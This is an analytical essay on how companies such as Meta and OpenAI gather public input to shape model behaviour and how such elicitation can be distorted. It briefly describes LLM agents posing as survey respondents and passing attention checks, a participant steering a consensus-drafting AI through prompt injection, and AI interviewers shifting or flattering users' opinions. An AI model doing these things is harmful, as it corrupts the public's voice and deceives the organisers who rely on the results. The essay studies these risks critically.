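Meta made no commitment before the 2023 forum to act on the results, and Democracy Technologies found some participants confused about why the company was consulting them. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer (2024) wrote for Meta that the company was publishing the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them too. Later that year, Meta said that the participants' input had been important in shaping its AI products, but it did not name a change. When the 2024 results came out, Stanford and Meta promised in *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab) that Meta would disclose more about how it was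 using the findings and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants about this.

Meta's overview of all its forums, updated in June 2026, gives one example of a change. After the 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, the company added "mute assist", which automatically detects speech, to the tools it offers creators of public virtual worlds. The overview lists no change to a chatbot or an agent from the later forums, and neither do Meta's separate accounts of the 2024 and 2025 forums on agents. Meta says that its forums often deal with long-term questions, so the results may take time to affect its decisions. That explanation is reasonable for AI glasses but less so for a chatbot, because a chatbot's instructions can be changed quickly.

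In what they have published about the forums, neither Meta nor Stanford mentions training a model on the findings. Hewitt and colleagues have made the clearest use of the findings on AI models so far, treating the shifts in opinion as a standard for testing how chatbots influence people. They advise against training models to meet that standard, because a model could move opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means.

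## OpenAI's use of ranked answers to revise its Model Spec

Unlike Meta's forums, OpenAI's studies were tied to a document that the results could change, the Model Spec. First published in May 2024, it describes how the company's models should behave, and staff use it in training and testing. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and credits them with some of the changes made that February. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, describes a fuller study, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sample answers and staff turned the rankings into proposed changes to the Spec.

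Each rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can vary a "system" rule. Developers and users can override the defaults below these. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate character overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it is less likely to change higher-level rules in response to public input.

### Ranking instead of writing rules

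Each participant saw five to 20 questions that a user might ask a chatbot, with four answers to each. A model had written three of the answers to reflect different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o had written the fourth. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. They also rated criteria that the researchers had prepared, such as staying neutral, and could add their own.

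*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by OpenAI researchers, published many of these criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, the list of things to avoid included an answer that "hints that those less-well off are lazy". Hardly anyone asked to write rules for a chatbot would think of this fault, but it is easy to notice in an answer, much as STELA's participants noticed what was wrong with sample dialogues. Ranking also means that someone like the buffalo keeper in Gujarat does not have to generalise to every caller.

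However, she can only rank the answers she is given. If all four name a medicine and none includes a question about how long the buffalo has been eating poorly, her ranking cannot show that the question was missing. The OpenAI answers expressed different opinions, which is useful for finding where people disagree but less useful for finding needs nobody has thought of. The researchers had also built the questions around 12 principles already in the Spec. A need the Spec overlooked would probably have come up only if a participant described it in a comment.

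To write comments, people have to put what they want into words, which ranking lets them avoid. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how well they can do this. They used language models to remove criteria that were unclear or did not follow the instructions, such as "I like this" and "No resignation form updated". The second probably meant something to the person who wrote it, and a fieldworker could have asked them what. The cleaned data still contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 questions.

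### What the 80 per cent agreement shows

OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with its rules by giving a reasoning model the text of the Spec and having it rank the same answers. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80 per cent of the time when it used GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

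Suppose a participant ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the ranker puts them in the order B, A, C, D. Four answers make six pairs, and the two rankings agree on five of them, or 83 per cent. If OpenAI counted agreement in this way, random rankings would have scored 50 per cent, and 80 per cent corresponds to slightly more than one such swap per question. A user receives only one answer, so a swap affects her only if it changes which answer comes first, as swapping A and B does.

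The figure is also weaker evidence about the Spec than it seems, because GPT-5 had already been trained on data about human preferences. It would probably rank a clear, polite answer above a rude one even without the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules, but does not report a comparison in which the same model ranked the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed close to 80 per cent in that test, it would mostly be due to GPT-5's earlier training rather than the Spec.

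The ranker could also make agreement look too low. Under the Spec, a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and OpenAI acknowledges that this rule could lead to quite different rankings. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the ranker applying a rule in a way OpenAI did not intend. The questions were also chosen because reasonable people might disagree about them, so agreement on everyday requests may well be higher.

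Agreement also depends on how different the answers are. In a later test, Hitzig and colleagues took the participants' favourite answers to 140 of the questions and had a model rewrite each one twice, once to meet more of the participants' criteria and once to be clearer and more helpful in general. They then asked 982 people to rank the three versions. A score based on the criteria predicted which of two versions a person would prefer only a little over 60 per cent of the time, but it matched the group's average ranking for about three-quarters of the pairs. This test used a different score, so the results are not directly comparable with the 80 per cent. But all three versions came from an answer people already liked, so they differed less in quality. Some of the agreement in the original study may reflect how easy it was to spot the worst answer.

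### Two routes from rankings to a proposed rule

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model read the rankings and participants' explanations, looked for patterns and proposed new wording. The Model Spec Ranker then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and the system kept proposals that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The proposals were largely the same whether the team gave the model conversations in large batches or one at a time.

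In the other route, a researcher read the participants' preferences and drafted changes to the Model Spec. A reasoning model then judged whether the participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it.

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI does not describe the conversation, but an example in the Spec shows why such a need is easy to overlook. A user writes that they have lost their job and cannot pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. A list of hardware shops would correctly answer the question. If people rank that answer last, a model looking for patterns might infer that they wanted a warmer tone, whereas a person is more likely to connect the rope with the lost job.

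The researcher's route would not work for a million participants, because one person cannot read that many explanations. The automated route could handle that many, but it tests proposals on GPT-5, the same ranker whose interpretation of the Spec caused some of the disagreements. A change might succeed because it suits GPT-5, even if another model or a human reader would find it less clear. OpenAI notes that the results can change with the model used.

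Both routes also derive general rules from opinions about particular answers. A participant who liked a gentle reply to one desperate user did not say how a chatbot should treat everyone who asks about rope. OpenAI accepts that it could be sure people support a proposed change only by asking them about the change and its effects on the model's behaviour.

### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

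OpenAI's staff sorted the proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec was already meant to say but did not make clear, and changes of principle. The proposals then went through internal review. Two summaries of the announcement, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the same three outcomes. The last column of the table shows what happened to each in the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published that October.

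| Proposal | Decision | Reason given | Spec of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever its subject | Adopted | Clarifies the existing rule | Includes the new wording |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Could enable individual targeting on a large scale | Forbids targeted manipulation, at root level |
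| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards need more research and product work | Bars erotica except in contexts such as art or science, at system level |

The old wording of the first rule allowed "general persuasive political content". The new wording says the permission also covers content about a particular politician, party or campaign. Under the October Spec, a model should write a speech for a candidate but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

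OpenAI made other changes. Its *Model Release Notes* for 12 September 2025 credit the study with several improvements but do not describe them individually. One of these may be the October Spec's example allowing a model to criticise "conversion therapy" as unscientific and harmful, since pseudoscience was one of the areas of disagreement. The notes on the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 versions do not mention the study, and they list no change to the rules on tailored political content or erotica for adults.

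There is good reason to refuse tailored political content. The danger comes from someone sending a different letter to each of a million voters, but a participant who ranks four versions of a letter sees only one user. The rule can also make the model less helpful to ordinary users, though. In one of the Spec's examples, a father of two who plans to vote for a candidate asks the model to change his mind. The model may give him relevant information and general arguments, but it may not tailor its persuasion to him, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant who ranked the more personal answer first may have been right about what would help him.

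The decision on erotica is little evidence for or against the study's influence, because OpenAI had already intended to allow erotica in suitable settings. According to a note in the Spec, users had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first version. The adopted change is also only weak evidence, because a clarification restates what the company believes it already meant. The clarification may still prevent needless refusals. To show that participants had power over the Spec, OpenAI would have to point to a principle it changed because of them, and none of the three decisions in the table does this.

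### English readers who never saw the proposals

Participants had to be able to read English, though they could write their explanations in their own language. About a third lived in the United States, and others came from countries including Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. In India's 2011 census, only about one person in ten reported speaking English as a first, second or third language, so the Indian participants came from a small and comparatively well-educated part of the population. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, where few women in polygynous marriages could have read the answers.

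Translation would have allowed more people to take part, and a model could have read the answers aloud to those who cannot read. But participants might rank a clumsy Gujarati translation below a fluent one for reasons unrelated to the Spec, and listeners would find four long answers hard to remember. Two short recordings would be easier to compare, though each comparison would yield less information. OpenAI lists the English requirement among the study's limitations, and weighting the results could not make up for it.

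OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals, though it acknowledges that the proposals may not match what participants meant. The earlier pilots had asked people about proposed rules, so the company knew how to get such feedback. It could also reach the participants again, since 685 of them returned for Hitzig and colleagues' later test, which asked them to rank new answers but not to judge changes to the Spec.

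People who find rules hard to read could still have checked the proposals. OpenAI could have shown them two answers to the same question, one following the old rule and one following the new, and asked whether the second was what they had wanted. For the political rule, it could then have briefly explained the risks of targeting and asked again. If people still wanted tailored content, the company could have refused, but both sides would have known that they disagreed about values, not just facts.

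### Public goals with expert rules, and principles drawn from reasons

*Chain of Alignment* (2024), by Andrew Konya and colleagues, takes a different approach, in which the public sets the goals and experts write the rules. The researchers tested it on three kinds of chatbot conversation related to mental health:

1. Members of the US public say in an online dialogue what they want a chatbot to achieve, and vote on one another's suggestions.
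2. A ranking that rewards agreement across groups picks out the goals with the broadest support.
3. Mental health experts write rules for answers that should achieve those goals.
4. A language model scores answers by the rules. Developers can use the scores in training or to check a model before release.

At least 96 per cent of the US public supported the resulting goals, with a margin of error of two points. The system's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' judgements of how well answers met the goals. Given one answer that met the goals and one that did not, the system would score the one that met them higher about 96 per cent of the time.

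This division of labour would suit the buffalo keeper. She can say that she wants the animal to recover without wasting money on the wrong medicine, and a vet knows which questions to ask first. It would have worked less well for the people on life parole in San Francisco, because an expert without their experience might have sent them straight to the parole officer. Near-unanimous support is also easier to get for a goal than for a rule. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to keep a distressed user safe, but people may disagree about whether it should urge her to call a crisis line when she has said she doesn't want to. The experts settle such questions, and even when their judgements agree with the scores, the public might have settled them differently.

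Grounded Constitutional AI, a method published in 2026, uses a language model to draft principles. It builds on Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a model reads records of which answers people preferred and infers principles that would explain their choices. Many principles can explain the same choice, because the records do not show whether a person picked an answer for being shorter, kinder or more accurate. The newer method therefore also uses the reasons people gave. It adds general principles drawn from what people said they value in AI, since remarks about particular answers may not mention those values.

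In the researchers' evaluation, people preferred the resulting constitution to one produced by the older method, both for themselves and for governing AI more widely. They also found it more coherent, more morally grounded and more pluralistic. Unlike OpenAI's participants, these people got to judge the finished principles. But they were comparing documents, and a well-written list of principles can appeal to people without making a model behave better. The method also depends on people giving reasons, so researchers would learn less from someone who can point to the better answer but cannot say why.

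### Should the company have the last word?

According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a broad group from across the company, including research, product, safety, policy and legal staff, approves the final version. OpenAI argues that many reviewers catch more than one would, because nobody can keep in mind everything a model does, how it was trained and what effects it may have. It also found that its staff can often agree once they have written down a trade-off precisely.

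The study supports part of this argument. Participants judged each kind of behaviour separately, so someone could favour erotica without having to consider children's safety. Reviewers also had to ask whether a model could reliably infer a user's intentions, which the rankings could not show.

But such expertise justifies giving staff only a part in the decision. The reviewers all work for OpenAI and share its interests. One of the Spec's three goals is to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm, which is reasonable for a business but could lead the company to refuse something users need. Even a varied group of employees is also unlikely to include anyone who shares a basic phone with her in-laws.

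For *Going public* (2023), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and other experts about how companies handle public participation. The interviewees thought participation could help make AI benefit society, but described it as expensive, scattered across separate teams and hard to apply to general-purpose systems with no clear setting. They worried about exploiting participants, and companies had little incentive to be open about what they did. Groves and colleagues concluded that the resulting approach was piecemeal, gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

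Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, and they took place before OpenAI's study. OpenAI has since been more open than the interviews would suggest. It published its data, the method's weaknesses and its reasons for rejecting two popular proposals, so outsiders can dispute its decisions. The earlier conclusion about power still fits, because participants did not choose the questions or approve the wording, and they had no right of appeal. OpenAI recognises that a process with so many automated steps may lack legitimacy because people find those steps hard to follow.

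OpenAI could share some of this power without setting its safety rules by survey. It could keep a veto over root rules and commit in advance to following public preferences on some defaults that users can override and where a mistake would do little harm. When it refuses a proposal to change a rule above that level, it could let participants or an independent panel send the proposal back for a second review and a published reply. Giving the public more say over defaults would matter most to people who never change a setting, including those who don't know they can.

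## How elicitation can be manipulated

If companies let the public decide more about how a model behaves, some people will have more reason to rig the result. Courtesy bias and a sponsor's choice of questions can distort an elicitation even when nobody cheats. Fake participants, real participants who misstate their views to get their way, and an AI system that distorts what people meant when it interviews them or summarises their answers can also make the results wrong.

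### False participants

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) describes a program that fills in online surveys while posing as a person. It gives each fake respondent an age, income, level of schooling and home state, and uses earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks, which researchers add to surveys to catch bots and people who aren't reading the questions. A completed survey costs about five cents to produce and might pay $1.50.

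A few fake respondents can reverse a close result. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. In a poll of that size, a one-point lead is only 16 people. Most questions about how a model should behave are not this close. If 80 per cent of 1,600 people want an agent to ask before it pays a bill, adding 52 fake opponents would only lower the figure to 77.5 per cent.

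Small groups are much easier to distort. In the forum on AI glasses, the 14 or so Americans who had not finished high school rated company control over public use at 1.1 out of 10 on average. The forum's live discussion makes faking difficult, but in an ordinary online survey, five fake participants who claimed the same schooling and answered 8 would raise the average to 2.9, within the range of the better-educated groups. Westwood's program can pose as such a participant. When it posed as someone who had not finished high school, it got only 30 per cent of US state capitals right, compared with 95.5 per cent as a postgraduate, and it made more spelling mistakes.

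Fake respondents can bias a study even if their operator only wants the fee. Westwood had the program take part in a repeat of an experiment on whether Americans would rather attack a dictatorship than a democracy. It correctly guessed what the researchers expected to find in 84.7 per cent of trials, and its answers supported that expectation more strongly than people's answers had. This resembles courtesy bias, but there is no person whose real opinion a better interviewer could draw out.

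*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that completing one survey is much easier than staying in a well-run panel, where the company tracks each account over time and looks for suspicious patterns. It also criticises Westwood for withholding the code, though publishing it would have helped fraudsters too. One of the five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

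Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, have since measured the problem. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that best distinguished the two groups. Only 2.4 per cent of the people failed any of the five. Online, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked things up, so these figures are not exact counts of AI agents.

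The survey also asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among the people questioned in person. Once the researchers removed the suspected AI responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person group. This is a problem for anyone who surveys the public about AI, because the fake respondents made people look more tolerant of AI than they were.

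One agent, whose designer knew all the tests in advance, was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. That cost would deter someone who wants the payment, but not a company or government that wants a particular answer.

Real people can also use AI to write their answers. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3 per cent said they had used AI to answer open questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. People who answer with AI may still be giving their genuine opinions, but a chatbot's wording can easily leave out the odd, specific details that make an open question worth asking.

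### What the checks cost

Panel companies are responding with stricter identity checks. According to Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), the firm requires a mobile number with a major US carrier and looks for a match in public records, such as voter or vehicle registrations. This should stop many fake respondents, but it would also exclude someone who has no phone contract, does not drive and cannot vote. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity.

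The buffalo keeper in Gujarat shares a phone with her husband's family. Fraud checks often treat several responses from one device as suspicious, so a system might accept her sister-in-law's answers and reject hers. She probably has an Aadhaar number, but she may have good reason not to give it before answering questions about contraception or a corrupt official.

Harder tests have a similar drawback. Westwood warns that puzzles hard enough to stop an AI may also exclude people with little schooling and people answering in a second language. Zhang and colleagues rejected several tests because more than 16 per cent of the people they questioned in person failed them. The 2.4 per cent failure rate for the better tests could be higher among people who dictate their answers or have a relative type for them, since one of those tests looks for unusual typing.

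Westwood suggests that researchers may have to return to face-to-face interviews, which also suit people with low literacy. A fieldworker can see that a participant exists without asking for identity papers. But visits are expensive, participants lose working time, and some women need permission to attend. Interviewers can also invent interviews, and a village leader can choose who comes. A supervisor can check for both by revisiting a random selection of homes. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* recommends combining several ways of recruiting people. If villagers reached in person then give very different answers from those reached online, researchers know to investigate.

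### Organised voting

An open voting site such as Polis is also vulnerable to campaigns that send real supporters to vote. Taiwan used Polis for its 2015 consultation on Uber, through a process called vTaiwan. The consultation page, vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客*, told participants that the system was not a headcount and would show many people with the same opinion as a single point. Group-aware consensus, the score used for the American public's constitution, also offers some protection, because extra votes from one side cannot make up for a lack of support on the other.

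The score protects less well against people who want to block a statement. In the American exercise, a statement received on average at most about 49 votes from the smaller group. Suppose 90 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, giving it a score of 0.81. If six more people join the smaller group and vote against it, agreement in that group drops to about 80 per cent and the score drops to 0.72, just below the cut-off.

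Research on Community Notes, a system on the social network X, suggests that coordinated raters can push such scores up or down. Users write short corrections, called notes, to misleading posts, and X shows a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5 to 20 per cent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues found in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7 per cent of lower-quality notes over the threshold in the core of X's algorithm. X has since added defences. Verifying identities does not solve this, since real people can coordinate. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), a study of how to select arguments for deliberative polls, simulates groups of verified participants who all endorse the same planted argument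 to raise its score.

However, organised participation is not always manipulation. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng describe a Danish consultation on schools in which unionised teachers flooded the municipality's Facebook page with objections to the process itself. The researchers who ran the event summarised the debate as a map of hashtags, which made the teachers' protest look like one minor concern among many. Moderators can also obscure objections. In the Uber consultation, they deleted four comments accusing the government of failing to enforce the law, possibly because they were too long.

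People with little standing can often make others listen only by organising in large numbers, as the Norwegian metalworkers did. Defences should therefore target fake accounts and duplicate votes, not people who agree with each other. If organisers suspect a campaign, they could publish the results with and without its votes and let readers judge.

### When exaggeration pays

Suppose ten people rate, from 0 to 10, how readily a farm assistant should tell callers to fetch a vet. Nine say 4, and one believes the right answer is 6. If she says 6, the mean is 4.2. If she says 10, the mean rises to 4.6, which is closer to the 6 she wants. The median, or middle value, is 4 either way, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

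But the median can also hide strong feelings that are sincere. If four of the ten rate keeping call histories private at 10 because they share a phone, and the other six rate it at 4, the mean is 6.4 but the median is 4. An organiser who switches to medians to stop exaggeration may also overlook a minority with an urgent need.

People can also gain by ranking answers dishonestly. Suppose five people rank answers A, B and C, and each answer gets two points for a first place and one for a second. Three people prefer A, then B, then C, and two prefer B, then A, then C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B pretend to like A least, A drops to 6 points and B wins. This matters for training because the usual way of learning from preference data in effect combines people's choices by this kind of point count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023.

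Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what raters could gain by lying when their choices train a model. One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. Say that the first rater cares only about warmth and the second only about precision:

| Answer | Warmth | Precision | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater pretends to dislike precision |
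|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Honest ratings lead to answer A. If the first rater claims to dislike precision as much as she likes warmth, she gets B, which is worth 0.75 to her instead of 0.5, and the second rater gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

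A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof method can give *k* raters as little as 1/*k* of the benefit they would get from the best model, or a tenth for ten raters. This is because a theorem about voting implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options. Raters who mostly agree would lose much less than in this worst case.

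They therefore propose a compromise. Their method estimates separately how much each rater values each quality, such as warmth, and takes the median across raters. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. Raters can still gain a little by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater compares more answers. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the loss of quality compared with the best model is at most about

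$$\sqrt{d/k}+k\sqrt{d/n}$$

where *d* is the number of qualities and *n* is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The first term arises because a median differs from an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second arises because the method can only estimate each person's tastes roughly. If the number of raters doubles, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep this term the same. That is a lot to ask of someone who has to listen to every answer.

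The guarantee also assumes that what a rater wants is a weighted sum of known qualities, that the comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour, and that the model can change each quality independently of the others. These are strong assumptions, and language models satisfy them loosely at best. For instance, making a reply shorter often makes it less precise.

Strategic answers have probably not been a serious problem in the AI projects described so far. Most participants had little to gain and did not know how the organisers would combine their answers. That could change if a company promised to follow the result. People who learned to exaggerate would then have an advantage over those who answered honestly.

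### An interviewer that changes people's minds

AI interviewers and moderators may influence the views they are supposed to collect. In DeliberationBench, Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans chat with one of six models. The study covered 65 proposals from four deliberative polls, on AI, climate policy, voting, and taxes and benefits. About 44 per cent of those who discussed the proposals said that the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.9 points on the political questions and 1.3 on the AI questions. Some of that movement will be because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice.

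The correlation between the average shifts and those in the deliberative polls is unlikely to be due to chance, either for the AI proposals (p = 0.01) or for the others (p = 0.02). But a positive correlation does not rule out a large unwanted influence. Suppose a deliberative poll moved support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and a chatbot moved it by +2, +1 and 0. The correlation would be perfect, even though the chatbot left support for every proposal one point higher than the poll did.

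A correlation between averages also does not show that people changed their minds for similar reasons, or that the same kinds of people did. Participants' views moved closer together in the deliberative polls. After the chats, views were slightly more spread out, though the difference from people who had chatted about travel was not statistically significant. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that chatbots may be more likely than a room of strangers to tell users what they want to hear.

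Participants rated GPT-5 well below the other models on several qualities, yet all six models shifted opinions to a similar extent. High satisfaction with an AI interviewer is therefore weak evidence that it did not change people's views. The models in this study were told to discuss the subject, and one that only asks questions should have less influence. Organisers could test this by recording people's opinions before and after the interview and comparing the change with that of people who answered the same questions on a form.

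### Summaries and simulated people

When thousands of people answer open questions, nobody at the developer is likely to read every answer, so what the developer learns depends largely on the summary. In a 2024 paper, Yusen Zhang and colleagues tested nine language models on summarising reviews, social media posts and transcripts that contained differing views. They reported that the summaries often under-represented some groups' views. Human-written summaries had the same fault, so going back to human summarisers would not be enough.

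Instructions and further rounds of comment can affect whether an AI-written consensus includes minority views. ASHABot's instructions told GPT-4 to leave out the minority's answer, while a Google DeepMind system was designed to do nearly the opposite. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported that this system drafted a group statement, collected members' criticisms and revised the draft to include points from dissenters. But those members could read the draft and criticize it in writing. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (2025) warns that a participant can also write a contribution that steers the AI drafting the consensus.

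Even software that generates no text can oversimplify. Moats and Tseng found that Polis sorted participants in the Uber consultation into four groups on the first day of voting, three on the second and two on the third. The final two groups looked like supporters and opponents of Uber, but many comments received votes from both.

Some researchers go further and have a model answer on people's behalf. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes earlier work that compared models' opinions with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States and found large differences. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in psychological testing, adds that simulated answers can vary less than real ones, which is a serious fault when the purpose is to find needs that few people share.

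People who do not write have also contributed little of the text that models are trained on. A model that plays the buffalo keeper will mostly repeat what others have written about women like her. Its answer might well be that she needs help remembering when she last treated the animal, which researchers in the Banjara settlement assumed until farmers corrected them. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* describes a safer use, in which simulated answers help determine which survey questions to put to real people. A fieldworker could similarly use a simulation to practise an interview, provided that none of its answers are included in the results.

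### Reading the record back

The go-between is probably the most serious of these problems for people with low literacy. Few of them take part in the online surveys that fake respondents target, although fraud checks can shut them out of new ones. Nearly everything they contribute passes through an interviewer, a translator, speech recognition or a summary. Unlike a participant who reads well, the buffalo keeper cannot check the transcript and object. If she says she wants to know which office is holding up her ₹2,000 and the summary reads "wants faster payments", the mistake will probably go uncorrected.

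Courts have long dealt with this problem. India's Code of Criminal Procedure of 1973 required a court to read a witness's evidence back and correct it if necessary. If the record was in a language the witness did not understand, someone had to interpret it for them. A judge who did not accept a correction could note the witness's objection alongside the original record. The code that replaced it in 2024 kept these rules.

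An AI project could do much the same:

1. At the end of the interview, a fieldworker or a recorded voice reads a short version of the record in the participant's own language.
2. The participant corrects it aloud, and the project keeps the recording of her words with the corrected text.
3. After the staff have merged many people's answers into a rule, they play some of the participants an answer that follows the rule and ask whether it is what they meant.
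4. If a participant objects and the staff keep the rule, they record the objection with it.

The third step matters because a record can be accurate while the rule based on it is wrong. STELA did not ask participants to check its rules, and OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, though both groups of participants could read.

Courtesy bias makes it less reliable to read the record back to people, since many will tell a polite visitor that it is right. "What should I change?" is a better question, and someone other than the interviewer should ask it. In a small share of sessions, the person reading the record aloud could also misstate one detail on purpose and correct it straight afterwards. If few people object to the mistake, agreement with the rest of the record is weak evidence that it is accurate.

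The participant should also hear the record before the fieldworker leaves, in the same private place as the interview. If the fieldworker calls a shared phone later instead, her mother-in-law could hear her answers.

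## What training keeps of the preferences collected

Reading the record back to a participant can confirm what she wanted, but a model trained on that record may still not learn it. The answers she chose between may not have included the one she needed, and training combines her choices with those of people who want something else. The fullest evidence on missing answers comes from Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers at Meta collected in 2025 to capture more varied preferences than earlier datasets did. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset and the large survey behind it.

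### Fifteen thousand people and 21 models

YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched the national populations on age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Meta's model Llama 3.3. The other three expressed different values, two on opposite sides and one in between.

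Most of these contrasts came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who found two main dimensions in worldwide surveys of values. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. In the study, researchers scored each participant on both dimensions, then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o score the answers.

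People varied widely within each country, but the five countries looked much alike. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41 per cent of the human scores fell within the models' range.

That figure probably exaggerates the gap. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which Americans picked 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. The default usually leaned the same way as the other models, so many of the omitted choices agreed with them. Including those choices would have biased the figure the other way, because people often had two answers with that leaning to choose from. About 14 of each person's 20 requests concerned these two dimensions, and without the default choices a typical American had five or six left. The human scores are also based on so few choices that people who want much the same thing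 will get different scores by chance.

The lack of variety among the models' answers is better established, and it matters more for training. Developers usually collect preferences by drawing up to four answers independently from one or more models. On average, a set of four answers from one model included at least one traditional answer for 15 per cent of requests, and at least one survival answer for 30 per cent. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Someone who would rather be told to get back to work could not show that preference by choosing among these answers. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably help, since this can change the wording without changing the values.

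### Answers that differ on purpose

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which an answer is less likely to enter a set that already contains a similar one. In their version, one model writes all four answers together and is told to make them "represent diverse values". For the procrastinator, GPT-4o now offered a chat in one answer and suggested five minutes of work in another. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30 to 53 per cent.

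To find out whether this helps a model learn, Zhang and colleagues used requests from PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024. Its 1,500 participants came from 75 countries, but 99 per cent of the comparisons are in English. The participants talked to 21 models, often about values or contested subjects. The researchers prepared three sets of answers to these requests, and GPT-4o played a rater who always prefers, for example, the most traditional answer. They then trained a model on those choices and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained model or the original expressed the value more strongly.

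The table shows how often the larger of two Llama models won after training with direct preference optimisation, which learns from choices without a separate reward model. A result of 50 per cent means that training made no difference.

| Value to be learned | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
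| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |

Answers from one model, generated to be varied, were more useful than answers sampled independently from 21 models. The gain was not universal, as the smaller model won only 43 per cent of the time on survival values when the researchers put ten examples of preferred answers into its instructions instead of training it.

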